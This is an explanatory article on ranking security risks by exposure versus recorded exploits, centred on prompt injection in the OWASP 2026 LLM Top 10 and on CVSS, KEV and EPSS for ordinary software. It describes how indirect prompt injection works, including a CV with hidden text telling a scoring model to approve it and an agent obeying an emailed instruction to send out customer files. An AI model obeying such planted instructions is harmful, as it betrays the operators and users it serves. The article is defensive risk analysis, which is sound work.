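# Rating AI risks by exposure when observed exploit frequency is misleading

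## What exposure and exploit frequency measure

Risk rating in computer security ranks possible attacks by the harm they are likely to do, so that an organisation can decide which to deal with first. Raters use two main kinds of evidence. Exploit frequency is the number of recorded successful attacks of one kind in a given period. Exposure is the set of ways an attacker could reach and influence a system, whether or not anyone has used them. For software agents built on large language models (LLMs), the two can lead to very different rankings. Practitioners put an attack called prompt injection first in the 2026 risk list of OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation, although a ranking by incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

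### The terms of a risk assessment

A weakness, or vulnerability, is a flaw in a system or in the procedures around it that someone could use to do harm. A threat is any event or circumstance that could cause harm, such as a criminal's attack or a flood. Both definitions follow the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An exploit here means an attacker's successful use of a weakness, and an incident is any event in which a system's security fails, whether by attack or by accident. For example, an unlocked back door is a weakness and burglary is a threat. A burglar entering through that door is both an exploit and an incident.

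Risk combines impact, the size of the harm, with likelihood. NIST's guide splits likelihood into the chance that someone starts an attack and the chance that the attack, once started, does damage. For floods, disk failures and other events without an adversary, assessors using the guide estimate likelihood from historical evidence and empirical data. For attacks, they consider the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets. Attackers may also respond to a safeguard by changing their timing, target, resources or method, which the guide calls threat shifting. Floods do not adapt to safeguards in this way, which is a good reason to trust flood records further than attack records. Assessors may still take the frequency of attacks into account when an attack is almost certain to come within the period under study.

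Organisations rank risks because they lack the money and staff to fix every weakness. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) describes how this works in enterprise risk management (ERM). The people responsible for each system record its risks in a register, with a likelihood and an impact for each. The organisation merges the registers, and senior leaders, who also set the direction of the budget, rank the merged list. The report warns that an organisation that waits for an exhaustive list before acting may find that many of the risks have already occurred. Teams therefore rank risks on incomplete evidence, and the evidence they choose affects how the money is spent.

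### How prompt injection works

An LLM produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An LLM agent is an LLM connected to tools that let it search the web, open files, send email or run code. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user. The developer's standing instructions, the user's request and anything the agent fetches all reach the model as text. The model's output selects a tool and fills in its inputs, ordinary software runs the tool, and the result is added to the text the model reads next. NIST (2025) describes this loop in its guide to attacks on AI systems. A web page the agent has opened can therefore affect its later actions.

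Prompt injection exploits this arrangement. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a harmless example. A recruiter's software instructs a model to score CVs against a job's requirements, then supplies each candidate's CV. One candidate adds a line of hidden text telling the model to approve the application. If the model complies, the candidate gets an interview. This is indirect prompt injection, in which a model reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from the user or developer. The candidate didn't need access to the recruiter's software, only to write something it would later read. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, such as a recruiter who types a message into the same system to override the employer's scoring rules.

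The indirect form matters more for agents because an agent may read from many untrusted text channels. These are sources of text, such as email or web pages, that someone outside the operator's control can write to.

Engineers have fixed a similar fault in older technology. Telephone switches once took their control signals on the same line as the caller's voice, so a person who whistled the right tone could control the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) explains that whistling stopped working once a new signalling system, standard by the 1980s, carried commands on a separate channel. Databases were open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form meant for data. A parameterised query sends the command and the data separately, which prevents the database from running the data as a command.

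An LLM has no such second channel. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, points out that models process trusted and untrusted text as one stream of tokens. Developers label each piece of text with its source and train models to follow the labels. But *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify the speaker more by how the text sounds than by its label.

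Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give the problem a mathematical form. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, and a given token gets the same numbers whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. Suppose that an ideal detector has to tell from the model's internal numbers alone whether a piece of text is trusted, and that both sorts are equally common. Its lowest possible error rate is

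P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the numbers for trusted and untrusted text have the same distribution to 1 when the two distributions do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.9 even the ideal detector gets one piece in twenty wrong. For single tokens the overlap is obvious, since developers and strangers share a vocabulary. For the model's deeper layers, where each token's numbers also reflect the text around it, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not derive it.

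They conclude that no defence inside the shared pipeline can guarantee complete prevention. This conclusion does not cover designs that process the two kinds of text separately or let a program outside the model decide whether to use a tool. It also does not show how often attacks succeed in practice, which is the number a risk rater needs.

### From an opportunity to a recorded exploit

An attack has to pass through several stages before it appears in the incident record, the public databases of vulnerabilities, attacks and harms. A simple product keeps the stages apart:

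recorded exploits = opportunities × attempts per opportunity × share that succeed × share detected × share reported

For an agent, an opportunity is one occasion on which the model reads text that an outsider could have written. An attempt is an opportunity in which the text does contain a planted instruction. It succeeds if the agent carries the instruction out, someone detects it if they notice and recognise the cause, and it becomes a record if they then tell a public database. Exposure methods measure the first term, or something close to it, such as the number of channels through which opportunities arise. Frequency methods measure the final product. Harm depends on neither alone:

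harm = opportunities × attempts per opportunity × share that succeed × loss per success

Unlike observed exploit frequency, exposure includes loss and has no terms for detection or reporting. Quick detection can limit the loss, but the last term already counts that effect. The invented figures below, for two weaknesses over one year, show how much the two measures can differ.

| | Weakness A | Weakness B |
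|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Attempts per opportunity | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Share that succeed | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Successful attacks | 10 | 20 |
| Share detected | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Share reported | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Recorded exploits | 1 | 9 |
| Loss per success | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Harm | $500,000 | $100,000 |

A is a hundred times larger than B by exposure and five times larger by harm, but B is nine times larger by recorded exploits. Exposure gives the right order here, but only because of the losses chosen. If a success against A also cost $5,000, A's harm would fall to $50,000 and B should rank first.

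Ranking risks by exploit frequency is reliable when harm per recorded exploit is about the same for every risk on the list. That ratio equals the loss per successful exploit divided by the product of the detected and reported shares. Ranking by exposure is reliable when harm per opportunity is about the same for every risk. That ratio equals attempts per opportunity, times the share of attempts that succeed, times the loss per success. Either ranking can still be correct if its ratio varies somewhat, provided the risks differ more in the number of recorded exploits or opportunities being ranked.

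The first four quantities closely match factors in FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025), a standard for expressing security risk in numbers. Opportunities correspond to contact frequency, attempts per opportunity to probability of action, the share of attempts that succeed to susceptibility, and the loss per success to loss magnitude. The model has no factor for detection or reporting because it estimates losses, not database entries. According to the institute's introductory guide, *FAIR Terminology 101*, an organisation can estimate the frequency of losses from its own loss data or, if it has none, from the number of threat events and the chance that each one succeeds.

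Researchers have measured some of the steps in an indirect prompt injection attack. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for planted instructions and confirmed them on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. The study then ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing such instructions. Smaller models reading plain text complied in up to 8% of trials, and compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the structure of the page. Multiplying the prevalence of these pages by the compliance rates suggests that an agent reading pages at random would follow a planted instruction between once in 1.5 million pages and once in 60 million.

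That is a rough background rate. The search relied on known phrases, so it missed injections worded in other ways. The confirmed pages sat on only 285 hosts, which most agents will never visit and a few may visit constantly. The sites' own operators placed about four-fifths of the injections, and many in the wider dataset served to protect content or identify bots rather than to steal. An attacker with a particular victim in mind would not wait for a chance visit if an email would work. The rate also leaves out how much harm each successful injection does, which is far less for a spoiled summary than for a stolen password.

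### Ranking kinds of risk and ranking systems

People who argue about exposure and frequency are often trying to rank different things. Some are ranking kinds of risk, as OWASP's list does, to decide, for example, whether developers should worry more about prompt injection or leaks of confidential data. Others are ranking systems, as when a bank with forty agents wants to know which of them to fix first.

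The Frontier Model Forum brief shows why ranking types of attack and ranking systems can give different results. An injection that achieves little against an agent in a closed environment with few permissions could lead to stolen data or unauthorised changes if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials. Prompt injection has a single place in a ranking of attack types, but two agents that are equally easy to fool may be at opposite ends of a ranking of systems. David C takes the potential impact to be the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

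Exposure suits the second job better than the first. Agents in one organisation often run on the same model and behind the same filters, so the share of attempted attacks that succeed may vary little between them, but the number of untrusted text channels and the power of their tools vary much more. The bank can assess both without waiting for an attack. Public databases are less useful to the bank because most of their entries concern systems it doesn't run.

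Exposure has no common unit across different kinds of risk. The number of pages read is a reasonable measure for prompt injection, and the number of installed packages for tampered software components, but one can't be converted into the other. Successful attacks are easier to compare because they can be counted the same way for each kind of risk, though the shares detected and reported may differ.

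Defences affect exploit counts and exposure measures differently. Inherent risk is the risk before counting defences; the NIST glossary entry *Inherent Risk* describes it as risk in the absence of focused action by management to alter its severity. Residual risk, according to the entry *residual risk*, is what remains after security measures are in place. A filter lowers the share of attempts that succeed, closing a channel removes opportunities, and removing a tool reduces the loss from each success. Exploit counts come from systems with their defences in place, so they reflect residual risk. Exposure measures are usually closer to inherent risk, unless the defence works by closing channels.

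A weakness may produce few successful attacks because organisations spend heavily on stopping them. Its residual risk is then small but its inherent risk is large, and a team that cut the spending because of the low count would soon face the inherent risk. Residual risk is still the better starting point for deciding where to spend more, since existing spending already deals with the rest. David C advises owners of LLM systems to treat prompt injection as a residual risk that no product can fully remove.

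Some people rank risks by exploit frequency because they see recorded attacks as the best evidence of what attackers do. They also argue that most exposure never leads to harm. Others rank by exposure, arguing that there are too few recorded attacks to rate new systems such as LLM agents, and that defence and under-reporting distort the record. They point out that a team can already measure how open these systems are to attack. A third group starts with an estimate based on exposure and gives recorded losses more weight as reliable records accumulate.

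## Why prompt injection ranked first by vote and twelfth by incidents in 2026

Earlier editions of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranked risks by practitioners' judgement alone. For the August 2026 edition, the project also counted recorded incidents. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told the software security company ReversingLabs that this was the first year with enough data to influence the ranking. Practitioners again put prompt injection first, but it ranked twelfth by recorded incidents.

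The vote collects opinions about risk rather than measuring exposure. Voters may consider how open systems are to an attack, how much harm it could do, or how often they have seen it at work. Exposure is still central to OWASP's case for keeping prompt injection first. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post by Invicti, which sells application security tools, quotes the OWASP document as placing the risk "everywhere a model reads untrusted input". Each tool or data source that a developer connects to an agent gives outsiders another place to plant instructions. Outsiders can also hide instructions in images, audio or video, and an instruction that reaches an agent's long-term memory can affect every later session that reads that memory.

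### The incident data and the final list

The project gathered records of 7,714 incidents and built software classifiers to sort the 6,639 records (86%) that had enough detail. Rock Lambros, who led the project with Wilson, lists the four sources in RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026). Three are databases of software vulnerabilities: CVE, the main public catalogue of known flaws; GitHub Security Advisories; and OSV, which covers open-source software. The fourth, AIAAIC, collects reports of harm involving AI and automated systems.

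Vulnerability databases can include flaws that researchers have found but nobody has used in an attack. Some of what OWASP counts as incidents may therefore be flaws that were never exploited, so prompt injection's twelfth place is only a rough guide to how often it is exploited. OSV also republishes entries from other databases, including GitHub's, so one flaw can appear more than once unless someone removes the duplicates. The rank also doesn't show the number of records, which could be hundreds or a handful.

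The final list, with each risk's place in the 2025 edition, was as follows.

| 2026 | Risk | What it covers | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input that makes a model act against its developer's intentions | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Leaks of personal, financial or other confidential data | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Agents with more tools, permissions or autonomy than their task needs | 6 |
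| 4 | Supply chain | Faulty or tampered models, data and software from outside suppliers | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Corruption of a model through the data used to train or adjust it | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Requests that run up excessive computing costs | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | False output credible enough for a person or program to act on | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Leaks of instructions and tool descriptions that users should not see | 7 |
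| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the numerical indexes a model uses to look up documents | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software acting on a model's output without checking it | 5 |

The list ranks risks relative to one another. Improper output handling fell five places even though its scope grew in 2026. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that it fell because the risks above it had become more urgent.

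### How many people voted

The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders favoured the vote because the list is meant to express a consensus, and because one year's incident records could be unreliable enough to wrongly overturn practitioners' collective judgement.

It is unclear how many experts the vote reflects. ReversingLabs and Invicti both refer to hundreds of practitioners, while Lambros describes the expert side of the comparison as a survey of roughly 29. In its announcement, OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of experts with contributing to the edition, which could include writing and reviewing as well as voting. Most likely, hundreds of people helped with the document and about 29 answered the survey. Lambros's figure is more specific, and as a co-leader he was in a position to know it. But ReversingLabs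 also attributes its larger number to the project leaders, and it describes those hundreds as weighing in on which risks matter most, so the accounts still conflict.

The difference affects how much weight the vote deserves. If 29 people were a random sample of practitioners and half of them named some risk as their main concern, the true share could easily be 18 percentage points higher or lower. With 300 people, the margin would be about six points. Volunteers for a security project are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger in both cases. When a year of incident data is noisy, there is good reason to rely on a vote by hundreds of practitioners, but less reason if only 29 voted.

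### Whether the weights put prompt injection first

ReversingLabs and Invicti both give the weights, but neither gives the formula that combined the two rankings. The simplest candidate is a weighted average of ranks:

score = 0.75 × rank in the vote + 0.25 × rank in the incident record

A lower score means a higher rank. Prompt injection scores 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75, so it ranks below a risk that came second by both vote and incidents, which scores 2.0.

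Sensitive information disclosure was probably such a risk. Invicti reports that it finished second and was the only entry on which the vote and the incident data fully agreed. If it held the same place in both rankings, its score equals that place, and it could finish behind prompt injection only if it was fourth or lower. The risks voted second and third would then have needed scores above 4 to finish behind it. To score that high, the risk voted second would have to be eleventh or lower in the incident record, and the risk voted third would have to be eighth or lower. Invicti singles out two wide gaps between vote and record, for prompt injection and misinformation, and mentions no others of that size. A plain average of ranks is therefore very unlikely to have produced the published order.

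Averaging scores could have put prompt injection first if it won the vote by a large enough margin, because scores, unlike ranks, preserve that margin. Suppose the project had put both measures on a scale from 0 to 1 and given the vote 75% of the weight. If prompt injection got 1 from the voters and 0 from the incident data, its combined score would be 0.75. A rival with 0.7 from the voters and 0.8 from the data would finish second with 0.725. If the voters had given that rival 0.8, it would have finished first with 0.8.

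The leaders described the weighting more loosely to ReversingLabs, saying that a quarter-weight can move an entry "by a tier" where perception and evidence are far apart, and that this balance determines every final position. Prompt injection ranked eleven places lower by incidents than by votes, yet it stayed first. According to Invicti, it holds the top spot mainly because OWASP believes that strong defences keep its incident count low.

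The 75/25 weights alone therefore do not explain why prompt injection ranked first. Either practitioners voted for it by a wide margin, or its incident count was judged misleading and set aside. The vote totals would show which. If the count was set aside, incident data had a weight of a quarter for most risks and almost none for prompt injection, the risk in dispute.

### What a kappa of 0.20 means

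Lambros reports the overall agreement between the practitioners and the incident record as a Cohen's kappa of 0.20, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

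Suppose two raters each sort 20 risks into ten high and ten low. They would agree on half by chance, so pₑ is 0.5. If they agree on 12 of the 20, pₒ is 0.6 and kappa is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.20. In this example, the ends of the reported interval correspond to agreement on 42% and 79% of the risks. So the practitioners and the record may agree slightly less than two random lists would, or fairly well. Lambros also interprets the interval as ruling out neither chance nor moderate agreement.

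The usual approximation for these invented raters gives a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.56, almost identical to the reported one. OWASP may have calculated its interval differently, but the match suggests that it compared about twenty items. If so, the interval is wide because there are few risk categories, and thousands more incidents would do little to narrow it.

Kappa also requires categories, but the vote and the incident count produced rankings. RockCyber's post does not explain how the project converted the rankings into categories, which affects the result. Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements as equally serious, so a risk ranked first by one rater and second by the other lowers agreement as much as one ranked first and twelfth. Weighted versions penalise the larger gap more. In any case, a single figure for the whole list cannot show whether the vote or the incident record was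 closer to the truth about prompt injection.

### Two explanations of the low count

OWASP attributes the low count to heavy spending on defence, which stops most attacks even though the danger remains large. Infosecurity Magazine quotes it as saying that teams "fight injection hard", so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. Patel gave ReversingLabs the same account and took the low number as a sign that defences are working. This explanation concerns the share of attempts that succeed, one step between an opportunity and a recorded exploit. If it is correct, the incident record roughly reflects residual risk but badly understates inherent risk. Neither Infosecurity Magazine nor Invicti supports it with figures for attacks blocked or money spent, so it remains a plausible hypothesis.

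Lambros offers a different explanation, based on the later steps of detection and reporting. A CVE entry describes a particular flaw in a particular version of a product. Prompt injection rarely fits that form because the model is working as designed, but on untrustworthy text. There is no version number to cite or patch to issue, and often no vendor accepts that anything is broken. Lambros concludes that the record undercounts prompt injection because it was built to count something else, and that the low kappa reflects badly matched categories more than expert error.

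Prompt injection is also hard to detect because monitoring tools check for errors, repeated attempts and malformed output, and a model that has followed a planted instruction may produce none of these. Its answer is fluent and confident, so the operator's dashboard shows a healthy system.

Both explanations imply that the incident count understates the risk, but they differ on how many attacks succeed. If OWASP is right that good defence keeps the count low, few do. If Lambros is right that the cause is poor recording, many may already have succeeded without leaving a record, which would make the residual risk larger too. Both explanations can be partly true. A database designed to accept prompt injection reports would help show which matters more, because it would quickly receive many reports if poor recording were the main cause and very few if good defence were.

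OWASP's risk categories overlap, which may further lower the count for prompt injection. Prompt injection is a method of attack, sensitive information disclosure is an outcome, and excessive agency is a condition of the system, so one event can involve all three. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an email, and an agent with access to every customer file obeys it and sends the files out. A news report would probably focus on the leaked files. If the classifiers gave each record only one label, they might have filed this one under disclosure and not counted the injection that caused the leak. ReversingLabs says the classifiers sorted the records but not whether a record could have several labels.

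### Misinformation and excessive agency

Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it came near the top in the incident record, the opposite of prompt injection. Invicti calls this the widest gap on the list. Misinformation rose from ninth place in 2025 to seventh, which Invicti considers probably still too low.

Invicti's explanation, drawn from OWASP's document, is that practitioners are thinking of an older use of LLMs. The 2025 entry was mostly about people who trusted a chatbot's fluent answer. A model's output now also triggers tools, becomes production code and directs other agents, so a wrong answer can lead to a wrong action. Invicti imagines a coding assistant that reports a nonexistent vulnerability as critical, and an on-call engineer who spends three hours looking for it.

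Some of the gap between the two risks may also come from visibility, given Lambros's point about what databases can count. Misinformation needs no attacker, and its victims can often see it. A customer who gets a false answer from a company's chatbot can save it and complain in public, and databases of AI harms collect that kind of report. A planted instruction is much harder for a victim to notice.

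Even so, the high count for misinformation is stronger evidence than the low count for prompt injection. Apart from duplicates and classification errors, each misinformation record describes something that went wrong, and any under-reporting would make the true number higher. A low count for prompt injection could mean that the danger is small, that defences work or that incidents are poorly recorded. Unlike attackers, model errors also do not adapt to safeguards, so their past frequency is a better guide to their future frequency.

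The vote and the incident record agreed much more closely on excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity, an agent security company that sponsors the project, says they agree most clearly on this risk. Invicti says the same, but also says they agree fully only on sensitive information disclosure. Invicti's two statements are compatible if it means that excessive agency showed the clearest agreement among the risks that changed place on the list.

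Jeremy London of Keeper Security, another security company, told ReversingLabs that the rise reflects a change in what developers build. Most LLM applications in 2024 were chat interfaces or single-step tools. By 2026, agents with memory, access to files and permission to carry out long tasks had become normal. Excessive agency combines greater exposure with a high rank in the incident record, so it is the best support in the OWASP data for ranking risks by exposure. It is also partly a measure of exposure, because it describes how much an attacker could do through an agent after fooling it.

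### Spending where the vote and the record agree

Lambros advises organisations to spend first on the risks that rank high in both the vote and the incident record, because two independent sources then agree. Where they disagree, either the category is poorly defined or the evidence lags, and Lambros considers neither a reason to spend first. On the 2026 list, this puts excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure ahead of prompt injection.

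If Lambros is right that the databases cannot record prompt injection properly, the vote and the databases will keep ranking it differently however much harm it does. An organisation that follows the advice and waits for the rankings to match could put off dealing with the risk indefinitely. The two sources are also not fully independent, because practitioners read about the same incidents that the databases collect.

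Some agreement is also likely to be luck. Two random orderings of the same list match in one position on average, however long the list is. OWASP found full agreement on one entry, sensitive information disclosure, so that match alone is weak evidence. The direct harm from leaks of personal and financial data is a stronger reason to spend on preventing them.

The order of spending may matter less than the rankings suggest, because the same measures reduce several of these risks. Lambros recommends giving an agent only the permissions its task needs and requiring authorisation for its actions, and argues that this is worthwhile whether prompt injection ranks first or twelfth. OWASP likewise advises developers to assume that someone will fool the model and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login and access-control software,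 gave ReversingLabs the example of a fooled agent that can reach one record instead of a whole database. Many of the people who give this advice work for companies that sell such controls. Wilson is also chief AI officer of the security company Exabeam (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...*).

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects that restricting agents can also weaken security, because an agent with less freedom is less able to find and repair faults in the system it runs on. He would rather focus on detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt. But a successful injection is hard to detect if Lambros is right that the model gives no sign of trouble.

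Lambros ends by advising organisations to adjust any published ranking with their own exposure data, and to trust those data over the ranking. A company whose agent opens email from strangers and can make payments has good reason to put prompt injection first, even if no database yet contains an attack on a similar system, while a company whose chatbot reads only the company's product manuals has little reason to.

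## The case for ranking by observed exploitation

Most published software flaws are never exploited, and time spent fixing those flaws delays fixes for the ones attackers use. People who rank risks by exploit frequency therefore want to set priorities based on evidence of attacks. They developed their methods mainly for ordinary software, where public databases name each flaw and sensors record attempts to exploit it.

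### More flaws than teams can fix

The names come from CVE, the catalogue that supplied part of OWASP's incident data. Each entry has an identifier with a year and a serial number, such as CVE-2023-1730, which software vendors, scanning tools and investigators can all use to identify the same flaw.

The catalogue is growing quickly. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries in 2026 by 13 November, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs*. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted slightly fewer in 2026 and 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search code for flaws.

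Attackers target few of these flaws. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024) found recorded exploitation for 13,807 of the 237,687 CVEs published by the end of May 2024, or about 6%. VulnCheck puts the exploited share at about 1.4%, and that share has held steady while the number of new CVEs a year has doubled. Cyentia counted failed attempts as well as successful ones, which probably explains part of the gap.

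The share of catalogued flaws that attackers exploit has held steady, but the catalogue is growing, so the number of exploited flaws is rising too. Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double...* (2026). But the number of flaws that nobody attacks has grown by tens of thousands.

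*Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), a NIST white paper, compares earlier findings that attackers had exploited about 5% of flaws and that companies fixed about 16% of theirs each month. Companies would therefore have capacity to spare if they knew which 5% to fix. The case for ranking by frequency depends on how well anyone can identify those flaws.

### What severity scores miss

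Many organisations choose by severity instead. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates each flaw from 0 to 10 based on how hard it is to exploit, what access an attacker needs first, and how much an exploit could harm the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The score doesn't depend on whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. In an example from the SANS Internet Storm Center, a flaw that scores 9.8 but lies dormant in obscure software is less dangerous in practice than a 6.5 that ransomware gangs are using.

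In a 2014 study, Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci tested how well high CVSS scores identify the flaws that attackers use. They borrowed the case-control design that doctors used to link smoking with lung cancer. In that design, researchers compare people who have lung cancer (the cases) with similar people who don't (the controls) and look back to see how many in each group smoked. Here, exploitation takes the place of cancer and a high CVSS score takes the place of smoking.

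The cases were flaws that the security company Symantec had seen in real attacks. The researchers compared them with flaws from three collections: the US National Vulnerability Database, published demonstration exploits, and exploits that criminals traded. The comparison had to allow for the possibility that attackers preferred certain products and that Symantec detected more attacks in some years than in others. An early version of the study, *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013), lists the software, the year and the three kinds of impact as control variables. The researchers drew 400 random samples for each control and collection so that the result would not depend on a single draw.

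"Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies" found that fixing a software flaw only because it had a high severity score was little better than choosing flaws at random. A published demonstration exploit was a better indicator of risk, and an exploit for sale on criminal markets was better still.

Later data are kinder to severity scores. FIRST's *The EPSS Model*, a guide from the association of incident response teams that maintains CVSS, takes 139,473 flaws with scores as of 1 October 2023. Over the next 30 days, sensors recorded attempts against 4.0% of those that scored 7 or above and 1.2% of the rest. Case-control studies usually express such a difference as an odds ratio, which *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) defines as the odds of the outcome with the suspected factor divided by the odds without it. FIRST's counts give

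(3,166 / 76,858) ÷ (686 / 58,763) ≈ 3.5

so a high score multiplied the odds of attack by about three and a half.

The choice of control variables may explain some of the disagreement. The CVSS score is partly calculated from the three kinds of impact, so comparing flaws with equal impact removes much of the difference in their scores. Either way, severity predicts exploitation only weakly. Even where the odds ratio was 3.5, sensors recorded no exploit attempts that month against 96 of every 100 high-scoring flaws.

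### Lists of exploited flaws

The simplest alternative is to keep a list of the flaws that attackers have used. The best-known list is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Mell and Spring write that, besides evidence of exploitation, a flaw must have a CVE identifier, matter to systems that the US government or critical infrastructure uses, and have a remedy such as a patch. A 2021 directive required federal agencies to fix listed flaws by a deadline, usually within two weeks.

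The list is short enough to act on. In December 2024 it held 1,228 flaws, about 0.5% of all CVEs. It has grown faster since. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions from January to 27 November 2026, against 224 in the same period of 2025. Most of the 2026 additions are recent flaws, and 231 of them have a 2026 CVE number. But one 2026 batch included five Microsoft and Adobe flaws first catalogued between 2008 and 2010.

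A listing shows only that someone has used the flaw at some time. Cyentia Institute found that sensors had recorded attempts within the past week for half of the exploited flaws, but none for more than a year for a quarter of them. A team that treats every listed flaw as equally urgent will spend some of its time on attacks that have stopped.

CISA no longer ranks by exploitation alone. In June, CISA (2026) directed agencies to set their patching order by four factors: whether a flaw is in KEV, how exposed the affected system is, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful exploit would give them.

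### How EPSS estimates the chance of attack

KEV can't list a flaw before its first known use. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also hosts, is meant to provide earlier warning. It gives every published CVE a daily score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that someone will observe an attempt to exploit it in the next 30 days.

1. The developers collect information about each flaw. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), this includes the vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, the components of its CVSS score, mentions online and any published exploit code.
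2. Security companies and other partners supply dated records of attempted exploits. The records come from intrusion detection systems and from decoy computers set up to attract attackers.
3. A machine-learning model learns which features of a flaw tend to precede attempts. For version 3, Jacobs, Romanosky, Suciu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, used 6.4 million observed attempts.
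4. The developers test the model on a period it has not seen. They train it on 12 months of data that end two months before the present, then compare its predictions with what happened in those two months.
5. Each day they refresh the information from the first step and calculate new scores.

The records include attempts whether or not they succeeded. EPSS therefore estimates how likely it is that someone will try to exploit a vulnerability and that a sensor will detect the attempt. It doesn't account for the share of attempts that succeed or the loss from each success.

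The model also doesn't use a flaw's own history of exploitation as an input, although that seems the most obvious predictor. Mell and Spring reproduce the developers' explanation. The partners' data mark each flaw as either exploited or unknown. When the developers added past exploitation as an input, the model treated "unknown" as "not exploited" and gave very low scores to every flaw without a record. They removed the input so that EPSS, the leading frequency-based tool, would not treat a missing record as evidence of safety and could still warn about flaws before the first recorded attack. As a result, scores are too low for flaws already under attack, and the developers advise users to let direct evidence of exploitation override the score.

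The current version of EPSS, version 5, came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the model rates more than 318,000 CVEs. It scored 0.633 on a test where random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model would score 1. Version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data. Empirical Security builds the model and sells support for it, and outsiders can't easily repeat the test because FIRST doesn't publish the underlying data or the code.

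### A severity cut-off against an EPSS cut-off

FIRST judges a rule for choosing flaws by three measures. Effort is the share of all flaws that the rule tells a team to fix. Coverage is the share of attacked flaws that the rule selects, and efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers go on to target:

coverage = attacked flaws selected / all attacked flaws

efficiency = attacked flaws selected / all flaws selected

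A team could use either of two rules to choose which of the 139,473 flaws from October 2023 to fix. One is to fix every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or above. The other is to fix every flaw with an EPSS score of 0.1 or above, meaning at least a 10% chance of an observed exploit attempt within 30 days. Sensors recorded attempts against 3,852 of the flaws in those 30 days.

| | CVSS 7 or above | EPSS 0.1 or above |
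|---|---|---|
| Flaws selected | 80,024 | 3,735 |
| Attacked flaws selected | 3,166 | 2,435 |
| Attacked flaws missed | 686 | 1,417 |
| Effort | 57.4% | 2.7% |
| Coverage | 82.2% | 63.2% |
| Efficiency | 4.0% | 65.2% |

The severity rule requires about 25 fixes for each attacked flaw it catches, while the EPSS rule requires about 1.5. But the EPSS rule misses twice as many attacked flaws. A team that switched from the EPSS rule to the severity rule would catch 731 more attacked flaws but would have to make 76,289 more fixes, or about 104 for each additional flaw caught.

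FIRST stresses that 10% is an arbitrary threshold, and that a team with more money or less tolerance for risk could choose a lower one. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* makes a fairer comparison by keeping coverage equal, using about 239,000 flaws. To catch roughly three-quarters of the attacked flaws, a team would have to fix 50.7% of all flaws if it ranked them by severity, but only 6% if it ranked them by EPSS. According to FIRST, most organisations can fix 10% to 15% of their open flaws in a month. At that rate, the work would take three to five months when ranking by severity and less than one when ranking by EPSS.

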